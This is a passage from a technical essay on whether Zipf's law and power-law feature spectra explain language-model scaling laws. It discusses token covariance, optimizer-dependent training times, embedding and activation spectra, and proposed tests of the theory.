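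The design varies only vocabulary size, so it can't show whether a better Zipf fit causes higher scores. A larger vocabulary improves the fit, but it also shortens the sequences, keeps more words whole and adds parameters to the table that turns tokens into vectors. Any of these changes could raise the scores. A test of causation would hold vocabulary size fixed and change the frequency curve, for example by choosing different merges.

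Kim also varied vocabulary size, but broke the loss down by word. Increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the overall loss slightly, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The loss fell by about 0.1 nats on the 2,500 most common words and rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss still fell because the common words accounted for about 75% of it.

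Larger models with a fixed vocabulary also improved mainly on common words. This counts against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which a larger model improves by learning rarer words. A model learns how often "the" occurs almost immediately, but predicting where it will occur depends on grammar and meaning, and a large model can keep improving at this long after it has learned every word's frequency. The argument could still hold if the patterns that predict common words also have power-law frequencies, but word counts don't measure how often those patterns occur.

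### What the law shows when it holds

Even a perfect fit to Zipf's law would not show that a text contains much to learn. The oldest reason for doubt is random typing. The psychologist George Miller pointed out that a monkey at a keyboard would produce words with a Zipf-like distribution. Suppose that it hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability. Adding a letter to a word's length makes any particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 27 each time rank rises by a factor of about 26, which gives an exponent of

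s = ln 27 / ln 26 ≈ 1.01

Berman and Stapleton use the general form of this formula, ln(V + 1)/ln V for V symbols, to help explain why byte-pair encoding moves the exponent towards 1, but they call the explanation incomplete. The formula already gives 1.002 with 100 symbols, so increasing V further can explain almost none of the exponent's gradual approach to 1.

Researchers also dispute whether random typing explains Zipf's law in real language. *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* recounts Howes's 1968 objection that Miller's derivation assumes a word's probability depends strictly on its length. In the example above, all 26 one-letter words are equally common, as are all 676 two-letter words, so the curve falls in steps. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) compared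 random and real texts with three statistical tests and found that the two kinds of text were inconsistent, even when the random typist's parameters were set from the real text under comparison. Corral and colleagues add that simple versions of random typing can't produce some of the exponents found in real language.

These replies are good evidence that human language is not random typing, but they don't justify inferring a scaling law from Zipf's law. The monkey's text has a Zipf-like curve, yet a model that reads it one character at a time has nothing to learn, because all 27 keys are equally likely at every step. An untrained model that guesses uniformly already has the lowest possible loss, 3.30 nats per character, so the loss does not fall with scale.

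*Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2016) gives a more general derivation, showing that a mixture of distributions can follow Zipf's law even if none of them does on its own. In text, the hidden variable that determines which distribution applies might be the topic or the type of document. With s = 1, each tenfold band of ranks holds about the same share of running text, so words ranked 101 to 1,000 together occur about as often as those ranked 1,001 to 10,000. A mixture can spread probability this evenly if its components favour outcomes of very different rarity.

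This explanation suits large training sets, which mix many sources, but it assumes little about each component. The pool of biased coins from the first section is such a mixture, with the bias as the hidden variable. Suppose there are 20 coins and the model can identify each one. After n flips of a coin, the error in its estimated bias adds roughly 1/(2n) nats to the loss per flip, provided both sides have come up several times. With 10,000 flips of each coin, the excess is about 0.00005 nats. A model needs only 20 parameters to reach this loss, and a larger model does no better.

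## What Zipf's law implies for the covariance of tokens

If each token is a vector with a single 1, as in the three-word example, the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix is nearly the same list of numbers as the token frequencies. Premise 2, that this spectrum follows a power law, therefore adds almost nothing to Zipf's law.

Let p_k be the frequency of the k-th most common token. Feature k equals 1 with probability p_k, so its variance is p_k − p_k². Two different features are never 1 at the same time, so their covariance is −p_j p_k. *On the Structure, Covering, and Learning of Poisson Multinomial Distributions* (2015) derives the same entries for any variable that takes one of several categories. In matrix form,

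Σ = diag(p) − pp^T

where diag(p) has the frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp^T has p_j p_k in row j and column k. The eigenvalues of diag(p) are the frequencies themselves. Subtracting pp^T changes the variance along only one direction, and a standard result in linear algebra says that such a change can lower each eigenvalue but never push it below the next one down. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives

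p_1 ≥ λ_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ p_V ≥ λ_V = 0

Four tokens that follow Zipf's law with s = 1 show the pattern:

| Rank k | Frequency p_k | Eigenvalue λ_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0 |

With so few tokens, the eigenvalues are well below the frequencies, but the gap shrinks quickly as rank increases. At s = 1, the frequencies at ranks 1,000 and 1,001 differ by 0.1%, and λ_1000 must lie between them. So b = s for this encoding, and premise 2 holds as well as premise 1 does. Any bend in the frequency curve, such as the steeper fall among rare words in large collections, appears in the spectrum at the same rank.

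The choice of tokenizer also affects the covariance of tokens, because it affects their frequencies. According to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), frequency curves for English hardly differ between tokenizers, while those for Russian and Chinese differ more.

### The borderline at s = 1

The linear theories assume that b is above 1, and text has s close to 1. With an even target, the loss that remains after K directions is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which here is roughly the share of running text made up of tokens outside the K most common. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the shares are:

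| K | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

A power law would divide the loss by the same factor at each step. The column for s = 1.5 does this approximately, with a factor a little above 3, until K gets close to the size of the vocabulary. The column for s = 1 instead loses the same *amount* each time, about 0.20, so the loss falls with the logarithm of K:

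L(K) ≈ 1 − ln K / ln V

Fitting a power law to this curve gives an exponent of 0.20 between K = 100 and K = 1,000 and 0.39 between K = 1,000 and K = 10,000. On logarithmic axes, the curve bends downwards, whereas a curve approaching an irreducible loss flattens out.

Vocabulary size also matters much more at s = 1 than at s = 1.5. A vocabulary 100 times larger would raise the share outside the top 100 tokens from 0.54 to 0.68 at s = 1, but only from 0.073 to 0.076 at s = 1.5.

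If s is slightly above 1, the loss again follows a power law, at least for an unlimited vocabulary, but the exponent s − 1 is then extremely sensitive to s. Halving the loss takes about a million times as many directions if s is 1.05, about 1,000 times as many if s is 1.1, and about 47 times as many if s is 1.18. The exponents that Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues fitted to single books mostly lay between 0.84 and 1.18, a range that includes all three of these values as well as values that give no power law. A measured Zipf exponent is therefore far too imprecise to yield a useful prediction of α_N.

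An uneven target can also produce a power law at b = 1. If the squared weights w_k² fall as k^-0.3, for example, the loss falls as K^-0.3, as in the earlier derivation. But that exponent comes entirely from the target, and Zipf's law doesn't explain why the target would have that shape.

### How long gradient descent takes on Zipfian text

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how the borderline case affects training time. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. Their model is linear, with one row of V weights for each current token, and is trained to minimise squared error. The best weights in a row are the probabilities of each possible next token given that row's current token.

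In this model the eigenvalues are exactly the token frequencies, because Kunstner and Bach do not subtract the means. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law with exponent s. They also assume that the next-token probabilities, sorted separately for each current token, follow the same law, and they found this a reasonable approximation on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This second assumption makes the target even across rows, since every row starts equally far from its solution.

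With their step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in row k by 1 − k^-s. The first step solves the row for the most common token. At s = 1, the row for token 10,000 loses only 0.01% of its error per step. After t steps, the fraction of the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) that remains is

Σ k^-s (1 − k^-s)^(2t) / Σ k^-s

Sign descent is their stand-in for Adam, the optimizer behind many language models. It ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Adam does something similar by dividing each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Putting numbers into the formulas for both methods gives the steps needed to cut the excess loss to a tenth, with the best fixed step size for sign descent:

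| Zipf exponent s | Gradient descent, V = 50,000 | Gradient descent, V = 500,000 | Sign descent, V = 50,000 | Sign descent, V = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 | 450 | 55 | 140 |
| 1 | 5,500 | 42,000 | 250 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 160 | 300 | 960 |

Gradient descent does worst at s = 1 because rare tokens there are both slow to learn and responsible for much of the loss. With s = 0.5, the rarest of 50,000 tokens is only about 220 times rarer than the most common, so its row doesn't take very long to learn. With s = 1.5, the rarest token is 11 million times rarer, but tokens beyond rank 1,000 account for only 2% of the loss, so leaving them unlearned matters little. At s = 1, the rarest token is 50,000 times rarer than the most common, and tokens beyond rank 1,000 account for a third of the loss.

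Kunstner and Bach prove that, for large vocabularies at s = 1, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value grows as V^(1−ε). Halving the excess loss therefore takes a number of steps proportional to √V, and a nearly perfect fit takes a number almost proportional to V. The error falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, just as it fell with the logarithm of K. They conclude that the usual power law in training time holds only when s is above 1. At s = 1.5, their result agrees with the linear theory, whose exponent (b − 1)/b is 1/3.

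For sign descent at s = 1, the number of steps grows in proportion to √(V/ε) when ε is small. Rare tokens no longer slow it down, because their weights move as fast as any others. Overshooting limits it instead. A weight that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it, and these small errors add up. Smaller steps reduce the errors but make the run longer.

Kunstner and Bach estimate the advantage at about 100-fold for common vocabulary sizes. In the table it is 22-fold for 50,000 tokens, and it would be larger for a stricter target. At s = 1.5, gradient descent is faster. They also checked the predicted growth on real token pairs from OpenWebText, with vocabularies from 1,000 to about 32,000 tokens, and the prediction matched well after they fitted a constant for each method.

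So the scaling can change with the optimizer even when the text, model and spectrum stay the same. Where premise 4 concerns training time, it assumes gradient descent.

#### Does this hold beyond the bigram model?

A weakness of the bigram model is that it uses squared error, while language models minimise cross-entropy. Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, used cross-entropy but simplified the task further, so that the model learns only the overall token frequencies. Under exact Zipf data, gradient descent again needs almost V steps to reach a small fixed error, while the bound on the number of steps for sign descent grows only as (log V)², up to smaller factors.

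They arrived at this model by simplifying a one-layer Transformer trained on newspaper text. They froze everything except the output layer, then removed attention, then gave every token the same vector. Sign descent still outperformed gradient descent after each change.

Sign descent's advantage over ordinary gradient descent depends on batch size, however. Both theories mainly concern training on all the data at every step, while real training uses a small batch. With 10,000 Zipf-distributed tokens, Yadav and colleagues found that sign descent did worse than gradient descent with batches of 64 or 1,024 tokens and better with batches of 32,768. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) identifies a likely reason. When a token is missing from a batch, sign descent lowers its score by a full step, even if its predicted probability is already low. In gradient descent, the decrease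 shrinks along with the predicted probability.

It is also less clear that the optimizer changes α_D, which describes scaling with the amount of data rather than the number of steps. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) derives a steeper compute law for sign descent when noise is the bottleneck, and its experiments with Adam gave similar exponents. But *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compared seven optimizers on a single output layer and found that, after tuning, all of them had a data exponent of 1/3 and differed only in the constant in front of the power law.

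For language models, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting a separate scaling law for each optimizer gives unreliable parameters. Its more stable formula uses the same exponents for all optimizers and rescales N and D separately for each one. This is a practical way to fit the curves, but it can't show that the exponents are equal because it assumes they are.

### Dense token vectors

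Language models don't work with vectors of 50,000 entries for long. Their first layer turns each token into a dense vector, called an embedding, whose length d is the embedding width. In the smallest GPT-2 model, d is 768. Suppose that token k has an embedding v_k of length 1. Leaving the means in, the covariance matrix becomes

Σ = Σ_k p_k v_k v_k^T

If all the embeddings were at right angles to one another, the eigenvalues would again be the token frequencies. Any overlap changes them, and with two tokens it moves variance from the smaller eigenvalue to the larger one. For example, if two tokens have frequencies of 0.02 and 0.01 and their embeddings have an inner product of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.024 and 0.006. If the embeddings are identical, the eigenvalues are 0.03 and zero.

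Some overlap is unavoidable, because 768 dimensions have room for only 768 vectors at right angles to each other. The matrix therefore has at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues, which must add up to 1, the sum of all the token frequencies. At s = 1, the 768 most common tokens account for only 63% of the text, so the rarer tokens contribute the other 37% of that sum. If the rarer tokens' embeddings point in random directions, their contribution spreads almost evenly and adds roughly 0.0005 to every eigenvalue. That is more than the frequency of any token beyond about rank 180, so the spectrum would flatten from around there instead of continuing as a power law.

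Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, give a lemma that seems to contradict this. They need a power-law spectrum as a starting point for studying training with very low-precision numbers. They assume that the inner product of any two embeddings is at most of order 1/√d, which is typical of random vectors. According to the lemma, the k-th eigenvalue then approaches p_k as d grows.

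The proof uses a V × V matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ. Its diagonal entries are the frequencies, and its off-diagonal entries are √(p_i p_j) ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, where ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ is the inner product. By a standard inequality, each eigenvalue differs from the corresponding frequency by at most the overall size of the off-diagonal part, which is at most of order 1/√d.

This bound limits the absolute error, and token frequencies soon fall far below it. With d = 768 and a constant of 1 in the bound, an eigenvalue can be off by as much as 0.036. In a Zipfian vocabulary of 50,000, the two most common tokens have frequencies of 0.088 and 0.044, but the third, at 0.029, is below the bound. The embedding width would have to be about 130 million to bring the bound down to the frequency of token 1,000. The lemma is correct for a fixed rank k as d grows, but Huang and colleagues then adopt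 the power law for every rank up to d. The lemma doesn't justify extending the law to the tail, which is the part scaling theories need.

They also assume that the Zipf exponent s is above 1. As evidence they cite two datasets, Wikipedia and Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), but they give no fitted exponent for either. The lemma doesn't need this assumption, but the next step does. There they treat every eigenvalue beyond some rank r as background noise and show that the average of these eigenvalues shrinks as 1/d, because the sum of k^-s converges. At s = 1 the sum diverges and the average shrinks only slightly more slowly, as (log d)/d, but the "noise" accounts for much more of the variance. With d = 768 and r = 100, its share is 28% if s = 1, compared with 5% if s = 1.5.

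The near-orthogonality assumption is doubtful too. In their literature review, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the vectors inside language models crowd into a narrow cone. That evidence concerns vectors for tokens in context, whereas the lemma is about input embeddings, so it doesn't directly contradict the assumption. A cone also matters little if it comes from one component that all the vectors share, since subtracting the mean removes it. Clusters of similar vectors, such as those for words with related meanings, would be a bigger problem. Whether real embeddings have power-law spectra therefore has to be measured.

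### Order and context

Shuffling all the tokens in a corpus leaves their frequencies unchanged, so the covariance matrix and its spectrum also stay the same, but it destroys everything a model could learn from context. Kunstner and Bach point out that text made of independent draws would also satisfy their assumptions. Their model would learn from such text at the same relative rate as from real text that fits the assumptions, even though the current token would not help predict the next one.

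Language models learn much more than the frequencies of single tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and no knowledge of the language, a model can do no better than guess uniformly, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. If the token frequencies follow Zipf's law with s = 1, a model that knows only those frequencies can reach 7.6 nats. The losses calculated from the refitted DeepMind formula were between 2.2 and 2.8 nats, so the measured scaling law describes improvements at losses far below what single-token frequencies allow.

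Berman and Stapleton suggest that token order may matter less after heavy tokenization. They trained GPT-2 models on film reviews and found that as they merged more characters into each token, the average uncertainty in the models' predictions approached the value Zipf's law implies for independent tokens, and attention between nearby tokens weakened. Longer tokens absorb some local structure, such as the spelling of common words. But a model can also be uncertain because it has learned little from a small dataset, and losses below 3 nats would be impossible if tokens in ordinary training text were close to independent.

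A covariance matrix can account for the measured scaling law only if it includes context. It could use the covariance between tokens at different distances from each other, or features that describe whole passages.

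## Measured spectra of embeddings and learned features

Premise 3 is that the features a network computes from its data keep a power-law spectrum. Testing this requires collecting the network's feature vectors, computing their covariance matrix and checking whether its eigenvalues follow a power law. Token counts aren't enough, because a network replaces tokens with dense vectors and then mixes the vectors from a whole passage.

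Maloney and colleagues first examined network inputs, using CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs consist of 3,072 numbers each, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each token replaced by its 768-dimensional GPT-2 embedding. In both datasets the eigenvalues followed an approximate power law from about the tenth onwards, then fell steeply as the rank approached the number of dimensions or examples, whichever was smaller. Including more dimensions or examples lengthened the power-law range, but for text it could not span two factors of ten, because it began near rank 10 and there were only 768 dimensions.

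They next passed 15,000 of the photographs through a random layer with more outputs than inputs. A linear layer did not lengthen the power law, because its outputs are weighted sums of the same 3,072 numbers and any extra directions have no variance. When they added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the power law continued past rank 3,072, up to the limit set by the number of features or photographs, and the exponent fell slightly.

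Maloney and colleagues judged these fits from plots. They argue that their theory needs only an approximate power law, so it makes no difference if the true shape is, say, log-normal. That is reasonable for explaining why a loss curve looks like a power law over the same range, but predicting the curve's exponent takes more precision. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) reports fits to the CIFAR-10 spectrum of b = 1.29 for ranks 1 to 100 and b = 1.35 for ranks 11 to 200. With an even target, halving the loss takes 11 times as many directions if b = 1.29 and 7 times as many if b = 1.35.

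### Comparing whole densities

The steep fall at the end of these spectra is hard to interpret because a limited number of examples makes the largest measured eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. If every direction had a true variance of 1, and there were twice as many examples as dimensions, the measured eigenvalues would still range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A true power law therefore also bends at the end of a ranked plot, and nobody can tell by eye whether a particular bend is larger than limited sampling would produce.

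The blog post *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* removes this ambiguity. Its author assumed an exact power law, used a result from random matrix theory (the Silverstein equation) to calculate how the measured eigenvalues should be distributed for a given number of examples, and compared that density with the real one. On synthetic power-law data, the differences scattered evenly around zero. Natural data gave mixed results:

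| Data | Exponent b | Agreement with a power law |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pixels | none clear | very poor |
| CIFAR-10 after a random ReLU layer with 10,000 features | 1.22 | good except at small eigenvalues |
| Handwritten digits after the same kind of layer | none clear | poor |
| WikiText, 8,000-dimensional embedding, after ReLU | 1.00 | good, with some oscillation |
| WikiText, 4,000-dimensional embedding, after ReLU | 0.98 | similar |

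The result for raw CIFAR-10 is compatible with the straight line that Paquette and colleagues fitted over ranks 11 to 200, with an R² of 0.999, because 93% of the eigenvalues lie beyond rank 200. A density counts every eigenvalue equally, so it mostly reflects these small eigenvalues, which are also the ones that matter for extrapolation.

Where the fit is good, the remaining differences are systematic. In the ReLU features of CIFAR-10, the density oscillates around the theoretical curve in regular waves, each spanning about a factor of ten in eigenvalue. Similar waves appear around Zipf's law in word counts. These waves make a locally fitted exponent unreliable because a wave of this width that changes the density by only 10% changes its local slope by up to 0.27.

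#### What the WikiText fit measures

The good fit for WikiText is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. The data contained 100,000 tokens, 7,216 of them distinct, and every occurrence of a token had the same vector. The post doesn't mention training the embedding, so the vectors were probably random. Random vectors this wide overlap little, so the larger eigenvalues stay close to the token frequencies. Applying ReLU to random vectors produces other random vectors. Zipf's law alone would therefore give an exponent of 1.

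A covariance matrix built from one fixed vector per token ignores word order, even if the embedding is trained. The waves in the WikiText density therefore can't come from grammar or document structure. The GPT-2 embeddings that Maloney and colleagues used have the same limitation, although training may have given similar words similar vectors.

### Why a random layer keeps the exponent

Paquette and colleagues proved that a random layer preserves the exponent under certain conditions. The inputs must be Gaussian with b above 1, the layer's weights must be random, and its activation function must be a polynomial. If the polynomial has degree p, the k-th eigenvalue of the layer's features is proportional, up to constant factors, to

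((ln k)^(p−1) / k)^b

This holds for almost all the eigenvalues, and the last few can differ by further logarithmic factors.

Squaring (p = 2) shows where the formula comes from. Suppose input direction i has variance i^-b. Squaring a weighted sum of the inputs produces products of pairs of inputs, and the product of inputs i and j has a variance of about (ij)^-b. The new spectrum is essentially these variances sorted from largest to smallest. About (X ln X)/2 pairs have ij below X, so the k-th largest variance belongs to a pair with ij ≈ 2k/ln k. That variance is roughly (ln k / (2k))^b, the old power law with a logarithmic correction.

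A nonlinear layer lengthens the spectrum for the same reason. The 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph form 4.7 million pairs, and each pair can add a new direction.

The logarithm lowers the fitted exponent substantially at measurable ranks, although it does not change the exponent in the limit. Paquette and colleagues calculated how squaring, cubing and a related cubic function change a spectrum with b = 1.31. Lines fitted over ranks 11 to 200 had exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. With an even target, that would reduce the loss exponent from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. Halving the loss would take 9 times as many directions at 0.31, 59 times as many at 0.17 and about 100,000 times as many at 0.06. For cubing, the spectrum reaches its limiting shape only at ranks of a billion or more, far beyond any layer's width.

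Experiments suggest that something similar holds for ReLU and real data, which the theorem doesn't cover. A random ReLU or tanh layer flattened the fitted exponent by at most 0.26. Replacing CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian data that had the same covariance matrix changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few percent.

The requirement that b exceed 1 is harder to meet, because Zipf's law puts text at the boundary. Paquette and colleagues tried exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 and found that the spectrum could break into steps. Cubing the inputs produces a linear part and a cubic part, and for b below 1 the linear part can have much larger variances. The spectrum then follows the original power law until the linear directions run out, drops abruptly, and continues with the cubic ones. Both parts keep the original exponent, but because of the drop, no single power law describes the whole spectrum.

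#### A null model for measured spectra

Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, derived the spectrum expected from data whose only structure is a power-law hierarchy. In the model, hidden features have variances that fall as a power law, each observed feature is a random mixture of them, and the measurements may include noise. The theory gives the density of the bulk of the eigenvalues. It also gives the positions of the largest eigenvalues, which stand apart from the bulk, and how much they should vary between datasets.

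Fleig proposes this as a null model. If a measured spectrum departs from it by more than the expected variation, the data have some structure besides the hierarchy. The theory matched simulated data.

It predicts that noise adds a bulk of small eigenvalues that masks the weaker hidden features, so a measured power law can end early even if the underlying one continues. This bears directly on premise 3, because the point where the measured power law ends is then a poor guide to where scaling should stop.

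### Spectra inside trained networks

Training changes the exponent much more than a random layer does. Paquette and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and fitted the exponent of each layer's spectrum over ranks 11 to 200. They skipped the first ten ranks because the average images of the ten classes dominate them. The exponent for the input pixels was 1.35.

| Network | Flattest intermediate layer | Last layer |
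|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Convolutional network | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law over this range, with an R² of at least 0.97, which supports premise 3 in its loosest form. But the exponents within one trained ResNet ranged from 0.33 to 1.40, so it isn't clear which one should go into the formula for the loss. The untrained ResNet's exponents were between 1.13 and 1.34, much nearer to what the inheritance theorem suggests.

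In language models, the exponent also varies with layer and training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports power-law fits to Transformer activations before and after training. The exponent rose with depth and fell during training. It was largest in untrained deep layers, and after training it was often below 1. The paper links its best optimizer settings to measured exponents of 1.2 to 1.3, but how well the settings match the measurements depends on which layers one picks.

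#### Evidence from wider layers

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, offer a different kind of evidence. They trained models in the style of Meta's LLaMA, with 70 million to 250 million parameters, and varied the width D of the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. For each width they summarised the spectrum of the activations with two numbers:

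- The *hard rank* is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues.
- The *soft rank* is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance, which gives more weight to the tail.

The soft and hard ranks both equal the layer's width, D, if all the eigenvalues are the same. In the 70-million-parameter model, as D increased from 512 to 4,096, the soft rank grew as D^0.87 and the hard rank as D^0.44. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance.

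They did not fit a spectral exponent, but we can calculate how the two ranks would grow over the same widths if the spectrum were an exact power law:

| Spectrum | Growth of soft rank | Growth of hard rank |
|---|---|---|
| k^-0.8 | D^0.85 | D^0.50 |
| k^-1 | D^0.63 | D^0.26 |
| k^-1.5 | D^0.10 | D^0.02 |
| Measured, 70 million parameters | D^0.87 | D^0.44 |

The measurements are closest to b = 0.8. An exponent of 1.5, the example used for the linear theory, would leave both ranks almost constant. The comparison is rough because the hard-rank fit is noisy (R² = 0.25) and two summary numbers aren't enough to show that the spectrum is a power law. In the 130-million-parameter model, the soft rank grew as D^1.07, slightly faster than is possible under a fixed power law. Still, this evidence agrees with the direct fits that gave exponents below 1 after training.

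If the exponent is below 1, as at the Zipf borderline, any lasting scaling law would have to come from how the target is spread over the directions, and none of these measurements includes the target.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The eigendirections of a covariance matrix rarely correspond to recognisable concepts, so interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept. Because the dictionary has far more entries than the layer has dimensions, it can separate features that overlap in the original network. This overlap is known as superposition.

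Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 features on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model. They fitted power laws to three quantities:

| Quantity | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix | 0.54–0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mean squared activation of each feature | 1.03–1.27 | 0.74–0.86 |
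| Frequency with which each feature is active | 1.00–1.20 | 0.87–0.89 |

Only the first exponent comes from a covariance matrix, but it is not the b of the linear theory. The dictionary's covariance matrix counts each feature vector once, however often the feature is active. It therefore describes how the vectors are arranged, not how much the model's activations vary along them. If the features didn't overlap, their mean squared activations would be much closer to the right quantity.

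The feature frequencies fit Zipf's law well only in the middle of the range. Such a distribution would suit theories that start from discrete features or skills, but the rarest features are much rarer than a power law predicts, as are rare words in large collections of text. Part of this gap may be due to sample size, because Peter and Søgaard measured frequencies on 100,000 tokens, and a feature that is active once in a million tokens will usually not appear in a sample that small.

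Larger dictionaries gave slightly smaller exponents. They also tend to split one feature into several more specific ones, which changes the feature frequencies even when the language model stays the same. Because the second layer is close to the input, some features may also respond to particular tokens and therefore have the same frequencies as those tokens.

### Exponents of different things

Power-law exponents in this literature describe different things, and two of them may agree by coincidence. For example, *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that the scores a Pythia model gives to candidate next tokens, sorted from highest to lowest, have a fitted exponent of 1.57 to 1.62 after training. That exponent describes the model's output in a single context, while a covariance spectrum describes variation across many contexts, so neither exponent determines the other.

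*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared power laws with other distributions in the tails of weight-matrix eigenvalues, for models including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Most of the tests were inconclusive. They rarely favoured the power law, and when they did, it was usually over an exponential distribution, which is a weak alternative. These results don't apply to activations, but studies of activation spectra seldom run such comparisons, and an R² above 0.9 doesn't show that a power law fits better than other distributions.

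Layer width also limits the range of an activation spectrum, because a layer has no more eigenvalues than dimensions. A fit over ranks 11 to 200 covers only a factor of 18, while scaling laws hold over a far wider range. The linear theory has one feature per parameter, so a billion-parameter model would need a spectrum with up to a billion directions, but its layers may be only a few thousand wide.

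Maloney and colleagues recognise this mismatch. They address it by taking as features the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter, which are the features of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This gives one feature per parameter, but the activation spectra that most researchers have measured no longer test the premise directly.

### The circularity objection

If b measured in a fully trained language model gave the correct α_N in the linear formula, this would be an interesting relation between features and loss, but it would not show that a power law in the text caused the scaling law. Training produced both the features and the loss, and the spectrum might have its shape because of how the network learned. The same worry applies to any text spectrum that uses GPT-2's embedding, since GPT-2 is itself a language model.

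In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained small language models on the same web text with different batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and compared the models at the same loss. The spectra of their last-layer activations differed systematically, and changing the batch size affected the spectrum much more than changing the random seed. So the text and architecture alone don't determine the spectrum, and two models with the same loss can have different exponents.

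A measurement made early enough in training can avoid this circularity. Liu and colleagues used the tail exponent from early in training to rank batch sizes by how many tokens each would need to reach the target loss. Flatter tails were associated with faster learning, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 within an architecture. The relation also held in models with 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters.

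In the linear theory, the loss falls with training time as t^-(r/b). If the target-tail exponent r stays fixed, a steeper spectrum (larger b) slows learning, as in the experiment. With an even target, r equals b − 1, and a steeper spectrum speeds learning up. The result therefore fits better with a target that doesn't simply follow the spectrum.

Liu and colleagues' work falls short of testing premise 3. They estimated each exponent from a narrow window of ranks, such as 100 to 200, and moved the window to higher ranks for larger models. In the 36-layer models, only the deepest layer they measured gave a strong correlation. They also predicted the most efficient batch size rather than the exponent of a scaling law.

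### What a fair test would measure

Testing whether the spectrum explains a scaling law requires measuring the target as well as the spectrum. A power-law spectrum can't explain the scaling law if the target doesn't depend on the directions in the spectrum's tail. Conversely, *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives an example in which the loss follows a power law although the spectrum doesn't.

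In this example, the eigenvalues fall as e^-k, and each direction's contribution to the target falls as e^(-τk). Direction k takes about e^k time to learn, so after time t the model has learned about ln t directions. The remaining loss is proportional to e^(-τ ln t) = t^-τ. The loss therefore follows a power law in training time even though the spectrum does not, but it would still fall exponentially with the number of directions.

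The experimenter should therefore project the correct next-token predictions onto the eigendirections and measure how quickly the part beyond direction K shrinks as K grows, as Spigler and colleagues did for images. The features must depend on context. Repeating the measurement on shuffled text is a useful control, because any part of the spectrum that remains after shuffling reflects only token frequencies.

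The spectrum needs a stricter analysis than fitting a straight line over a chosen range. The examples should far outnumber the features, or the comparison should account for sampling, as the calculated densities do. Fits over several separate ranges would reveal a bend, and comparing a power law with log-normal and broken power-law alternatives would show whether the data can distinguish between them. Repeating the analysis at several network widths would show whether a wider network extends the same power law or produces a different one.

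To avoid circularity, the features should come from an untrained network or a small trained one, and the exponent should be predicted before the larger models are trained. The simplest test would freeze those features, train only a linear output layer on increasing numbers of them, and check whether its loss has the predicted exponent. Training the whole network on the same text would then show how much the exponent changes when the features can also change.

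## Whether large networks scale as linear models do

In one limit, premise 5 is a theorem. Near its starting weights w_0, a network's output is approximately

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w_0) + ∇f(x, w_0) · (w − w_0)

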